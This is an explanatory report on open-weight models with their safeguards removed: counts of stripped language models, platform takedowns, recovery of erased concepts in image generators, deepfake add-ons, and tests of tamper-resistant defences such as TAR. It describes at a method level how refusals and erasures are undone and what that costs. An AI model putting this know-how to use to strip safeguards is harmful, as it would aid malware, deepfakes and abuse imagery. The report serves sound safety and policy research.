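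The study links this growth to a separate model library that lets a developer install a model with a single command. Of the applications, 43% mention this library in their documentation, while only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of stripped models, which the library offers as standard, is used in 30% of the applications. Developers seem to have used what was easy to install and largely ignored the thousands of alternatives.

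The timing is good evidence that Heretic did not start the growth in applications. It is weaker evidence that the library did, because programmers were building more AI applications of every kind in 2025 and the study has no comparison with applications that use ordinary models.

Some people don't need to install anything. At least 110 of the applications connect to a messaging app, where users can chat with the model. One company commissioned a stripped model from an experienced producer and charges $0.20 per million input tokens to use it. Hosted stripped models were still rare in late 2025, when *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found only one among 529 models on a large marketplace for hosted models.

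### Why the totals differ

Lin and colleagues counted 11,598 models, close to the 12,360 repositories in the later study, but the two totals cover different things. The team started with 17,104 language models on Hugging Face and mapped which models and datasets each one came from. They then trained a program on 1,218 models labelled as having safeguards and 1,218 labelled as lacking them. The program classified the rest partly by their links to other models and datasets. For example, a model trained on a harmful dataset probably lacks safeguards, even if its description doesn't mention this.

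Lin and colleagues counted 11,598 models without proper safeguards, including some that never had safety training. The most popular one, with almost 20 million downloads, had not been stripped, because its developer released it without safeguards. About 75% of the total were compressed copies, which leaves roughly 2,950 other models. The total is therefore at least roughly four times the number of models that people have stripped.

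Lin and colleagues' data run from March 2022 to July 2025, so they include older models but none made with Heretic. At 89 originals a month, 10a Labs' count would have been about 1,600 by July 2025, little more than half of Lin and colleagues' 2,950. Their wider definition and earlier start probably explain most of the gap.

The count also depends on the search terms. Sokhansanj found 8,608 repositories by September 2025, using search terms that included "roleplay". Many people use role-play models for fiction, and some of these models may never have had safeguards to remove.

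NPR reported, in a story carried by Michigan Public, that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. That count leaves out models stripped by fine-tuning. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported more than 6,500 in July under three common labels. These press counts depend on uploaders labelling their models, which may be why they are only about half of 10a Labs' total.

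| Source | What it counted | Data up to | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Models without safeguards, including copies and models never trained to refuse | July 2025 | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | Repositories matching a list of terms, including role-play | September 2025 | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | Stripped models since 2024, copies, merges and harmful datasets | March 2026 | 12,360 |
| Michigan Public | Models listed as abliterated | May 2026 | Over 6,000 |
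| Stokel-Walker | Models with any of three labels | July 2026 | Over 6,500 |

Even the largest total is only about 0.4% of the 3 million models on Hugging Face.

### Downloads are not attacks

Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single popular model with its safeguards intact. Hugging Face doesn't publish how many people made these downloads. Someone who rents a new machine each day may download the same model each time. Someone else may download a model once and run it as a service for thousands of people.

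Lin and colleagues' figures imply a much larger total of about 179 million downloads. Ten models account for almost half of these, and several of them are early models that were never trained to refuse, so the total is a poor guide to demand for stripped models.

The applications give a better idea of what people do with the models. 10a Labs classified 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning their developers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. It classified the other 75% as ambiguous, with both legitimate and harmful uses. General chatbots made up 37% of all the applications, cybersecurity tools 16% and document processing tools 16%. Only nine were dedicated malware generators. Few of the applications seem to be popular, since together they had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, an average of about seven each.

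Lin and colleagues found a much lower share of malicious applications on GitHub: 14 of 229, or 6%. All 14 were for sexual role-play or storytelling, and the researchers considered most of the others harmless. Two security professionals reviewed each application, while 10a Labs relied on an AI classifier that nobody had checked. The later study also covers newer applications and uses different categories, so it is unclear how much of the difference is real.

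There is some direct evidence of criminal interest. Lin and colleagues searched 16,106 posts on three underground forums and found 32 about models without safeguards. Twenty advertised applications. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to set up a ready-made model at home as an alternative to paying for a criminal chatbot. These people had no reason to strip anything themselves. But 32 posts are little evidence of how often anyone used the models in a crime. Most of what is publicly known about that is anecdotal. For example, Michigan Public mentions a person in a chat room of Islamic State supporters who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" model.

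### What a downloader gets

A free copy may be badly made and still refuse some harmful requests. Lin and colleagues gave 55 harmful requests to 84 of the models they had classified as lacking safeguards. These models answered 69% of the requests on average, while models with safeguards answered 23%. The team counted refusals by searching for 227 typical phrases, which probably made the models look more cautious than they were. Sokhansanj had GPT-5 judge answers to 50 requests. Twenty modified models complied with 80.0% of them on average, and five unmodified ones with 19.2%.

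The average published model therefore still refuses far more harmful requests than the best ones, some of which refuse only about 1%. A downloader can try several, spending a few minutes on each, and keep the best. Compression makes little difference to refusals. In Lin and colleagues' test, compressed models answered 68% of the harmful requests, and the models they came from answered 72%.

Small stripped models are the most common. 10a Labs found that 41% had between 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and Sokhansanj found a peak at about 8 billion. Models of this size contain less knowledge than large ones, so many of the downloads will answer requests that the original would refuse, but the quality of the answers is limited. Larger stripped models exist too. In November 2026, Stokel-Walker found an account advertising an unrestricted version of one of the largest open-weight models, whose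 weights had been scheduled for release only a week earlier.

### What hosting platforms forbid

Hugging Face's rules ban content designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. They do not ban stripping itself. Uploaders must also take steps to reduce the risk that anyone will use their models to make child sexual abuse material or pro-terrorist content, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archived record of the rules. The company can remove content and suspend accounts. It also reserves the right to moderate other kinds of content if advances in AI create new risks, according to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*.

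A rule about purpose is hard to apply to a general model, because the same weights can be used to write a novel or a computer virus. In practice, much depends on how the uploader describes the model. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a stripped model whose name advertised it for cyberattacks. A month later, Stokel-Walker found that the same account still offered another stripped version of the same original, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Other accounts were still marketing models for cyberattacks. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed only that one.

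GitHub has a similar problem with applications. It bans projects designed to make child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. To decide whether a project breaks this rule, it considers how the developer configured and marketed it, according to GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*.

Lin and colleagues reported in 2025 that Hugging Face acted on stripped models only when users complained. About 16.5% of the models in their study were labelled as not for all audiences. Hugging Face shows visitors to these models a warning that they can dismiss with one click.

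Irene Solaiman, the company's head of policy, told a TechCrunch podcast in November 2026 that the platform had to be permissive because it wanted hobbyists with no institution behind them to be able to contribute. Stricter identity checks would make it easier to hold uploaders responsible but would put off some of these hobbyists. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip models themselves, but that offering the results to everyone was a different matter. This is a good argument for removing stripped models, since many people who would download one wouldn't bother to make their own.

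### How much a takedown raises the cost

If a platform removes one repository, a downloader loses only the time it takes to find another. Suppose a platform removes nine out of ten repositories at random. A stripped model with two copies disappears only if the platform removes the original and both copies, which has a probability of 0.9³, or 73%. For a model with nine copies, the probability is only 35%. The platform could remove models more reliably by tracing copies through their descriptions, which often name the original.

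But no single platform controls all the copies. Lin and colleagues found 33% of the models they studied on at least one of five other hosting sites. People who have already downloaded a model can also upload it again. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that pressure from payment companies led a site for sharing image models to ban those depicting real people. The site gave uploaders notice before removing the models, and users organised to save them and put about 5,000 on Hugging Face.

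Redistributors are a better target because they are concentrated. Removing the three largest accounts would affect about half of the compressed copies, though others could take over the work, much of which is already automated. One of the three disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies, after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs says copies of these models remain available elsewhere but gives no number. By May 2026, Weidmann was preparing for takedowns, according to Michigan Public, and wanted Heretic to stay available if platforms removed abliterated models.

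Even if every copy of a stripped model disappeared, an attacker with the original weights could strip them again. For a small model, this takes less than a dollar of computing and the time to learn a tool such as Heretic. Takedowns could achieve more with the largest models, because replacing one takes a rented cluster and perhaps $1,400 of failed attempts.

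## What does it take to undo the safeguards of open image generators?

Undoing the safeguards of an open image generator rarely takes a rented cluster, because the models researchers have studied most can be run and retrained on a home graphics card. Their safeguards differ from those of language models. A model that simply turns text into pictures hasn't learned to refuse requests, so an attacker has no refusals to train away. Developers instead check the finished pictures, remove unwanted pictures from the training data, or edit the weights so that the model no longer draws a particular thing.

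### From noise to a picture

Most open image generators are diffusion models. A developer trains one by adding random noise to captioned pictures and having a neural network predict the noise. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes it gradually, often in about 50 steps. A second network, the text encoder, turns the user's prompt into numbers that guide the noise removal. A third compresses pictures so that the model has less data to process. Stable Diffusion, a family of open models first released in 2022, compresses a picture of 512 by 512 pixels from 786,432 numbers to 16,384.

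Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, explain how the prompt affects each step. The model predicts the noise twice, once without the prompt ("plain") and once with it ("prompted"), and then exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = plain + α × (prompted − plain)

The larger α is, the more closely the picture follows the prompt.

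### Checking finished pictures

The simplest safeguard is a separate program that checks each finished picture and withholds it if it seems to show, for example, nudity. As with a language model's filters, anyone who runs an open model can leave this program out, which takes no data or extra computing. Pham and colleagues cite a 2022 guide that puts the time needed at five seconds.

Other safeguards steer the model away from unwanted content while it is making the picture. They don't change the weights either, so a user can leave them out too. Pham and colleagues tested seven safeguards, including two of this kind, and one of the two was the hardest of the seven to get around. But that result applies only when the safeguard is running, and someone with a downloaded copy has no reason to run it. The safeguard's strictest version could also change the whole content of a picture.

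### Cleaning the training data

A developer can try to keep a model from learning something by removing pictures of it before training. Removing known abuse imagery is not enough, because a model can combine things it has only seen separately. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend removing all pictures of children from datasets that include adult sexual content. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of filtering in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. For ethical and legal reasons, they used a harmless stand-in for abuse imagery, a picture of a child wearing glasses.

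Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 automatic ways to find pictures of children. The best found 94% of them, so millions would remain in the largest training datasets. The researchers then trained models from scratch on filtered data and had people judge the results. Filtering made the stand-in image harder to produce, but at most 12 prompts were enough to get one with high probability. After fine-tuning on 1,000 pictures, the filtered models needed about as few prompts as unfiltered ones. Fine-tuning could restore the ability even when filtering had been perfect. The paper concludes that current filtering gives "no protection to open-weight models".

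They measure the difficulty of misusing a model as a length of time:

total time = t₁ + t₂ × Q

Here t₁ is the time needed to adapt the model, t₂ is the time needed to make and check one picture, and Q is the number of attempts needed to make success likely. The developer of a closed model can try to make Q very large. For an open model, t₁ also has to be large, ideally close to the time needed to train a model from scratch. In practice, adapting an open model usually takes less than an hour on a small graphics processor.

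Filtering also made the models less useful. They were worse at drawing playgrounds, for example, and produced fewer young women when asked for a "woman" or "mother". An earlier team had gone further and removed all pictures of people. Its model drew no people when prompted for them, but few users would want an image generator with that limit.

These results don't directly apply to language models trained without dangerous texts, because an image generator needs much less new information to learn to draw one more kind of thing than a language model needs to learn a technical subject.

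### Editing a concept out of the weights

Retraining a model on cleaner data is expensive, so researchers have developed ways to edit a finished one. Concept erasure changes the weights so that the model no longer draws a chosen thing, such as an object, a celebrity, nudity or an artist's style. One of the best-known methods is Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD. It trains the model to make a new prediction whenever the prompt names the unwanted concept:

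new prediction = plain − η × (prompted − plain)

Both predictions on the right come from the original model, and η sets the strength of the erasure. The formula resembles the one for following a prompt, but with a minus sign. Suppose the original model predicts 0.2 for one number in the picture without a prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "Van Gogh". With η set to 1, the edited model learns to predict 0.2 − (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1, so it moves away from Van Gogh's style when a user asks for it.

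This training only covers prompts that name the concept, so the model may still be able to draw it in response to some other input.

### How often erased concepts came back

Six studies since 2023 have tested what it takes to undo these safeguards. Two of them further trained models whose weights had already been changed to erase certain concepts. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) fine-tuned such models on a consumer graphics card. In *Concept Score Relearning*, Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2026) briefly retrained both an older and a newer kind of image model.

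The other four studies did not change the model's weights, but looked for unusual inputs or interfered with the model while it was generating an image. They are the study by Pham and colleagues, *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025), *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), and *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

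| Study | Erasure methods | Computing | Data | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | 7 | One A100 | 6 to 30 pictures per concept | Objects recognisable in 58% of pictures, up from 10% |
| Liu and Zhang | 2 | One 24-gigabyte consumer card, under 7 minutes in timed runs | – | Objects recognisable in up to 77% of pictures on average, up from 0.5% |
| Lu and colleagues | 7 | Two professional graphics cards for the whole study | – | 0.6% to 71%, depending on the erasure method |
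| Weng and colleagues | 3 | – | One picture per test | Over 90% for methods not trained to resist attacks |
| Tae and colleagues | 6 | One A100 | No collected pictures | Nudity in 40% of tests on the older model and 50% on the newer one, up from 9% and 8% |
| Shi and colleagues | 6 | – | – | 40 of 67 combinations of method and concept |

The studies used different concepts and different ways of recognising them, so the percentages can't be used to rank the attacks.

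Pham and colleagues tested all seven methods they knew of by September 2023 for erasing concepts from Stable Diffusion. Each worked when a prompt named the erased concept directly but failed against specially constructed inputs. With those inputs, an automatic detector recognised two erased celebrities in 67% of pictures, up from 8%. Fifty people also rated how well pictures matched an erased artist's style, and the average score rose from 1.3 to 3.7 out of 5.

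Liu and Zhang give the clearest evidence on cost. Their two methods for recovering a concept took an average of about four and six minutes. At 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 450-watt graphics card uses less than a cent's worth of electricity in that time. But they only timed the recovery of one object, a cassette player, which even the original model drew recognisably in only 7% of pictures. Other objects would probably take about as long, since the length of the runs was fixed in advance.

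The results also depended on how the concept had been erased. For objects erased with ESD, one recovery method raised the average from 0.5% to 77%, slightly above the original model's 75%, but it reached only 49% on a second erasure method. The other recovery method reached 47% on ESD and 58% on the second erasure method. An attacker might therefore have to try both recovery methods, which would still take only about ten minutes per concept.

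### Hidden or removed?

An image generator may fail to draw something because it has lost the ability, which Lu and colleagues call destruction, or because the usual prompt no longer produces it, which they call avoidance. After avoidance, someone who knows another way to reach the image can still get it, just as a reader who knows the shelf can find a book missing from the library's catalogue.

Pham and colleagues found signs of avoidance. To check whether their special inputs had taught the models something new, they tried the same technique on things a model had rarely or never seen in training. It worked much worse, which suggests that the erased models still had most of what they needed to draw the concept.

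Lu and colleagues compared seven methods on ten objects and three artistic styles. They searched for inputs that would bring each concept back, and checked how well the edited models drew unrelated things.

| Erasure method | Erased concept recovered | Unrelated things still recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| Unified Concept Editing | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD, editing the layers that read the prompt | 65.9% | 71.3% |
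| RECE | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD, editing the other layers | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 52.2% |

The methods that were hardest to undo also did the most damage to the model's other pictures. Gradient ascent, for example, trains the model to get worse at depicting the concept being removed, which makes its other pictures worse too. A developer who wants a popular model therefore has a reason to choose a method that is easier to undo.

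A method can also pass one test and fail another. When Lu and colleagues gave the STEREO model a picture on which the original model had completed 10 of 50 steps, the erased concept returned in 21% of cases, compared with 3% for gradient ascent. Weng and colleagues saw a similar pattern with Receler, a method trained to resist hostile prompts. Such prompts raised the rate at which ESD models generated erased objects from 27% to 67%, while the rate for Receler stayed at 15%. Their own added defence reduced recovery by up to 40% in the hardest test, but it runs while the model generates an image, so the user of an open model can leave it out.

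The latest of these studies is less conclusive than its headline figure suggests. Shi and colleagues changed the models' internal activity while they generated images, and counted 26 of 28 combinations involving objects or nudity as recovered, but only 14 of 39 involving styles, characters and logos. The total of 40 uses the better result from two versions of the test for each combination; individually, the versions recovered 22 and 37. In a fresh test on one combination, a detector found the erased cat in 7 of 48 pictures, compared with none when the team made random changes. Some "recovered" pictures contained cat fur but no cat. The team also based the changes on the original model's activity, so the changes may have supplied some of the missing information.

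Tae and colleagues needed the original model as well. An attacker who has the original doesn't need to recover the erased concept, because that model can already draw it. Erasure can therefore protect an open model only if the developer never releases the unedited version. Stable Diffusion 1.4, which most of these studies used, has been public since 2022.

Even completely removing a concept from a model might not make an attacker's work much harder. The attacker would have to supply pictures of the concept, but Creţu and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can teach a model something it has never seen. For common subjects, restoring a concept that was removed rather than hidden probably takes some extra data and less than an hour of extra computing.

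### Add-ons for deepfakes

A general model may not know what a particular person looks like, so people who make deepfakes (realistic fake pictures of real people) often need to teach it a face rather than undo an edit. LoRA lets them do this with a small add-on that others can download and use.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 deepfake models on one large sharing site by the end of 2024. At least 80% were LoRA add-ons. Users had downloaded the models almost 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 times each. In a closer study of 2,083 deepfake models from two sites, 96% depicted women. The count relied on a celebrity tag, but some of the people depicted were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

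Making an add-on takes as few as 20 pictures, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 15 minutes. Hawkins and colleagues took these figures from tutorials and model descriptions and did not test them. Some of the most popular models used about 200 pictures. The 15-minute figure comes from a video promoting its own method, so it may be optimistic, and Creţu and colleagues' estimate of less than an hour is safer. They also report that adapting a model once took technical skill but now takes little.

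As with stripped language models, a few people made a large share of the supply. About 2,800 users had uploaded deepfake models, and one of them had uploaded 975. Half had uploaded only one model. Money doesn't seem to have been the main motive, at least on the site itself, where tips for all the models totaled roughly $1,500, or about four cents each.

After the site's later ban, users moved roughly 5,000 models to Hugging Face. That is about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted, so the ban may have made many of the rest harder to find. Someone who wants a picture of a classmate or colleague is unlikely to find a ready-made add-on for that person anyway, so what it takes to make one matters more to them than how many are available.

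### Abuse imagery

Casper and colleagues report that modified open diffusion models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse imagery. Their sources include 2024 work by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to have it removed. This is stronger evidence of actual misuse than download counts, because it concerns the tools used to make the imagery. It doesn't show how many offenders modified a model themselves and how many used someone else's version.

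Sharing sites can make such models harder to get. The site that Hawkins and colleagues studied reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed for abuse imagery and removing about five to ten models a month. The researchers found no models there intended for photorealistic pictures of minors, and they take this as a sign that takedowns can work when a site actively enforces its rules. But they searched only public pages, so they could not count privately shared models.

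### Compared with language models

| | Image generator | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out an external filter | No computing or data | No computing or data |
| Undoing a safeguard in the weights | Under 7 minutes on a consumer card | 5 minutes on an A100, for 8 billion parameters |
| Data | Up to 30 pictures for an erased concept, in the studies that give a number; 1,000 for filtered training data | From one request to about 5,000 examples |
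| What one successful run restores | Usually one concept | Answers to many kinds of harmful request |
| Checking the result | Looking at the pictures | Often requires knowledge of the subject |

Changing the weights takes similar resources for language models and image generators, but the results differ in scope. Refusal is a general behaviour, so removing it from a language model opens up many subjects at once. Recovering an erased concept in an image generator usually restores only that concept, so an attacker who wants ten may have to repeat the work ten times, which would take about an hour at a few minutes each.

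Checking the output is much easier with pictures, because even a beginner can see whether a picture shows what they asked for. The attacker therefore needs less expertise and wastes less time on failed attempts.

Consumer hardware is enough because open image generators are small. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has about one billion parameters, which take up 2 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Full fine-tuning takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, so it needs about 16 gigabytes plus working memory, which fits on a 24-gigabyte card. FLUX.1-dev, a more capable open model from 2024, has 12 billion parameters, and at 16 bits each these would fill the same card before training began. Quantisation and LoRA reduce the memory needed enough to fine-tune it at home. By comparison, the Kimi K3 download is 1.56 terabytes, 65 times the size of FLUX.1-dev's main network.

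Running the model is cheap too. According to Creţu and colleagues, generating one picture takes seconds on a graphics processor and minutes on an ordinary processor. A home user doesn't pay the monthly rent that makes the largest language models expensive to run. Larger image generators could add some of that cost, but only for people who need better pictures than the small models already make.

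## How should attacker effort be measured?

Creţu and colleagues measure the difficulty of misusing an image generator in time. Researchers who defend language models usually count training steps. A step is one update to the model's weights, calculated from a batch of examples. Step counts are an imprecise measure of effort, because 500 steps can take a few minutes of rented computing or several hours, depending on the size of the model and of the batch.

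Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so defences built into the weights can only make removing them harder. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) account for this by calling a safeguard tamper-resistant if the model still scores well on safety after a broad range of strong attacks by someone with limited computing, for example 500 steps of fine-tuning. They assume that nobody will spend a large share of what pretraining cost, because such an attacker could train a model without safeguards instead.

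A claim that a model is "tamper-resistant" is incomplete unless it states the attack budget, including the attacker's skill, tools and time. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compare this with the ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating, for example, means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

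### Steps, tokens, FLOP and dollars

Suppose several developers each report that a safeguard withstands 500 steps, but some use 20 examples per step and others use 160, with 200 tokens in each example. Such a difference is realistic, since *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) used an eighth as many examples per step as Qi and colleagues did in some of their attacks on the same defence. The table applies the standard formula to models of two sizes.

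| | 8 billion parameters, 20 examples per step | 8 billion, 160 examples | 70 billion, 20 examples | 70 billion, 160 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Tokens | 2 million | 16 million | 2 million | 16 million |
| FLOP | 9.6 × 10¹⁶ | 7.7 × 10¹⁷ | 8.4 × 10¹⁷ | 6.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| Time on one H100 | 4 minutes | 32 minutes | 35 minutes | 4 hours 40 minutes |
| Rental at $2.95 per hour | $0.20 | $1.57 | $1.72 | $13.77 |

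All four safeguards take the same number of steps to break, but the last costs 70 times as much in dollars as the first, though neither price would deter anyone. Casper and colleagues note that even when much stronger defences take thousands of steps to break, those steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

A token count accounts for the number and length of the examples but not the size of the model, while a FLOP count accounts for all three. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, prefer FLOP because the count doesn't depend on the processor or software, which can change running times by orders of magnitude. Readers can convert FLOP into energy, GPU-hours or dollars for a given machine. But a FLOP count doesn't measure memory, which is the bigger obstacle with a model as large as Kimi K3.

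Dollar costs are easier to understand, but they change with the market. Renting an H100 cost more than twice as much in late 2023 as in November 2026, so the same attack has become cheaper without any change in the defence.

None of these units counts skilled work. If an engineer needs two weeks to find out why the training keeps failing, the defence is a serious obstacle even if each run costs a dollar, but it would look weak measured in FLOP. Expert hours would capture the difference, but they are hard to measure, and they fall once there is a published solution to copy. A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, adds that an AI model may be able to do the engineering. In that case, the attacker's main remaining cost is computing.

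The number of attempts matters too. If each run has a probability p of success, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A defence that stops 70% of runs on average still gives someone who makes five runs an 83% chance of at least one success. On the small model in the first column, those five runs would cost a dollar in total.

### How small changes reverse a result

Tamirisa and colleagues developed one of the best-known defences, TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. During training, they repeatedly simulated a short fine-tuning attack on the model, measured how well it worked, and adjusted the original weights to make such attacks less effective. They mainly used TAR to suppress expert knowledge related to weapons and hacking in a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. They measured this knowledge with the same multiple-choice questions that Dombrowski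 and colleagues used.

The original model answered 70.5% of the biology questions correctly, where guessing would score 25%. After 26 different attacks, the TAR model averaged 35.2%, while models with other defences averaged 61% to 66%. TAR also lowered accuracy on subjects the model was supposed to still know, by 10.6 percentage points on average. TAR did much less to protect refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

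Qi, who led the two earlier studies of fine-tuning, and colleagues re-examined TAR and a second defence, RepNoise, which tries to turn the model's internal representations of harmful text into noise. They mostly used the kinds of attack that the original developers claimed their defences could withstand, but changed small details.

The first detail was random variation between runs. The RepNoise developers had always trained on the examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. In two of the three settings, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one. They also repeated three of the original attacks on TAR, five times each. TAR's developers had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on the biology questions to about 45%. In the reruns, each attack's best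 result was above 60%.

Attacks on both defences also worked more reliably with a widely used training program than with the developers' own code. Qi and colleagues found that TAR seemed to depend on making the first few steps of an attack unstable. A small adjustment to the training made the attack succeed consistently. Finding that adjustment took expertise, but the attack needed almost no extra computing.

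An early TAR model scored no better than chance on the biology questions in the standard test. Without any training, its accuracy rose above 45% when the researchers put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. A later TAR model didn't have this weakness, but it reacted too strongly to harmless biology questions.

Averages can also hide failures. The original TAR paper tested 28 attacks on biology knowledge, 20 of which trained on the same dataset with different settings. Only two of the 28 used LoRA, which largely broke the defence. If the model scored 28% after the other 26 attacks and 65% after the two LoRA attacks, the average would be 31%, which looks close to guessing, but an attacker who chose LoRA would get 65%. LoRA is also the cheaper form of fine-tuning, so many attackers would probably try it first.

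The current version of the TAR paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps. The version that Qi and colleagues examined claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps, and their successful attacks used 1,000.

### A stripped model has to stay useful

If a test only counts refusals, a ruined model can look like a successful attack. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters and chose the settings that gave the highest harmfulness score. The model's accuracy on a general test of knowledge and reasoning fell from 59% to 18%. Guessing would score about 10%, so the model would have been little help to anyone.

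Some defences try to cause this kind of damage. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, divide 15 recent defences into two groups. The first tries to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. The second lets harmful training proceed but tries to make the model's general ability collapse as a result. A test that measured only refusals would count a defence of the second kind as a failure even when it had worked.

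*Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a defence that makes a model give wrong answers to hazardous questions once its refusals are removed. In that state, an undefended model got 52% of the critical details right and a defended one got 16%. The researchers then tried to repair the defended model by training it for 3,000 steps on correct but harmless examples, but it still got only 16% of the details right. The share of answers with a fatal error fell from 83% to 42%, mainly because the model left details out or hedged. The experiment covered one model and an attacker who had no correct hazardous data, so it doesn't show what an expert with such data could restore.

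The defence must also leave the model useful. Tamirisa and colleagues note that a developer could get strong tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with noise. Dahlgren and Muhamed therefore multiply a score for safety by a score for general ability. They do this every 100 steps of a 500-step attack, because a single test at the end would not distinguish a model that fails after 50 steps from one that lasts for 400.

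TAR came last of the 11 models in the paper's comparison. It scored 0.917 for safety but only 0.144 for ability. Its combined score is 0.145 in the paper's table but 0.161 in the text. Guessing on questions with four options would earn more than 0.144, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer.

Multiplying the two scores penalises a loss of ability equally whether it happens before or during the attack. This is a drawback because a loss before the attack hurts honest users, while a loss during it hurts the attacker and may be what the developer wanted.

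### The TamperBench results

Hossain and colleagues tested nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had extra defences. Two attacks imitated ordinary users who fine-tune a model on harmless data, six trained the model on harmful examples in different ways, and one changed the model's internal activity without changing its weights. They tried 40 settings for each pair of model and attack, or 7,560 combinations in all.

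They then chose the most harmful result for each pair from the attempts that lowered the model's score on the general test by no more than 10% of its starting value. A model that started at 45%, for example, had to score at least 40.5%. A separate program rated the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were.

Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. The three strongest attacks did about equally well across the 21 models. A form of the jailbreak-tuning that Murphy and colleagues had used on closed models averaged 0.84, ordinary full fine-tuning 0.82, and LoRA 0.81. An attacker therefore loses very little by choosing LoRA, the cheapest of the three. Fine-tuning on harmless data was much weaker, averaging 0.35 on a Llama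 3 model with 8 billion parameters, compared with 0.85 for the malicious attacks. The attack on internal activity also had a fairly mild effect on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

An attack may achieve little even when the final score is high. One Mistral model reached 0.90, but it had already scored 0.64 before anyone tampered with it.

The researchers also ran a smaller test on two larger models, with 30 settings per attack instead of 40.

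| Attack and model family | Score at 8 billion parameters | Score of the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, Qwen3 | 0.81 | 0.86 at 32 billion |
| Jailbreak-tuning, Qwen3 | 0.89 | 0.88 at 32 billion |
| LoRA, Llama 3 | 0.83 | 0.93 at 70 billion |

The larger models were about as easy to strip as the small ones, or slightly easier.

Of the five defended models, the TAR model resisted attack best. Its worst score was 0.12 lower than that of the same Llama model without the defence. But before any attack, it scored only about 18% on the general test, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Eight percentage points of this loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. The 10% cap applies only to losses during the attack, so an attack on this model could count as successful with a general score of about 16%. Such a model would be of little use to attackers or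 honest users.

Hossain and colleagues then themselves applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood all the attacks. Four defences left average harmfulness on two of the models within 0.04 of the undefended level. Two others cut the Llama models' general scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, and the models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness after the malicious attacks.

Some defences did work against a weaker attack. The researchers limited it to 64 steps and made only 2% of the training data harmful, then tuned two defences to resist it. A defence called Booster reduced a Qwen3 model's harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, and a version of TAR reduced a Llama 3 model's score from 0.39 to 0.22. After full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, every model with either defence still scored at least 0.82.

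A developer could truthfully describe the same Qwen3 model as well protected or almost unprotected, depending on the attack budget. The weak attack still matters because it resembles a business fine-tuning a model on data that contains a few harmful examples. Booster might prevent that kind of accident, even though it can't stop a determined attacker.

The full search would not cost an attacker much. If every attempt took 15 minutes on one H100, one search of 40 attempts would cost about $30, and all nine searches about $266. Most attackers would need far fewer attempts because they could start from settings that already worked for someone else.

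### Claimed and tested resistance

Casper and colleagues compare what developers of defences report with what outside testers find. The developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. According to the outside tests, the best defences last for only several hundred steps. (Models that never learned the dangerous material, because their developers filtered the pretraining data, have resisted for longer.)

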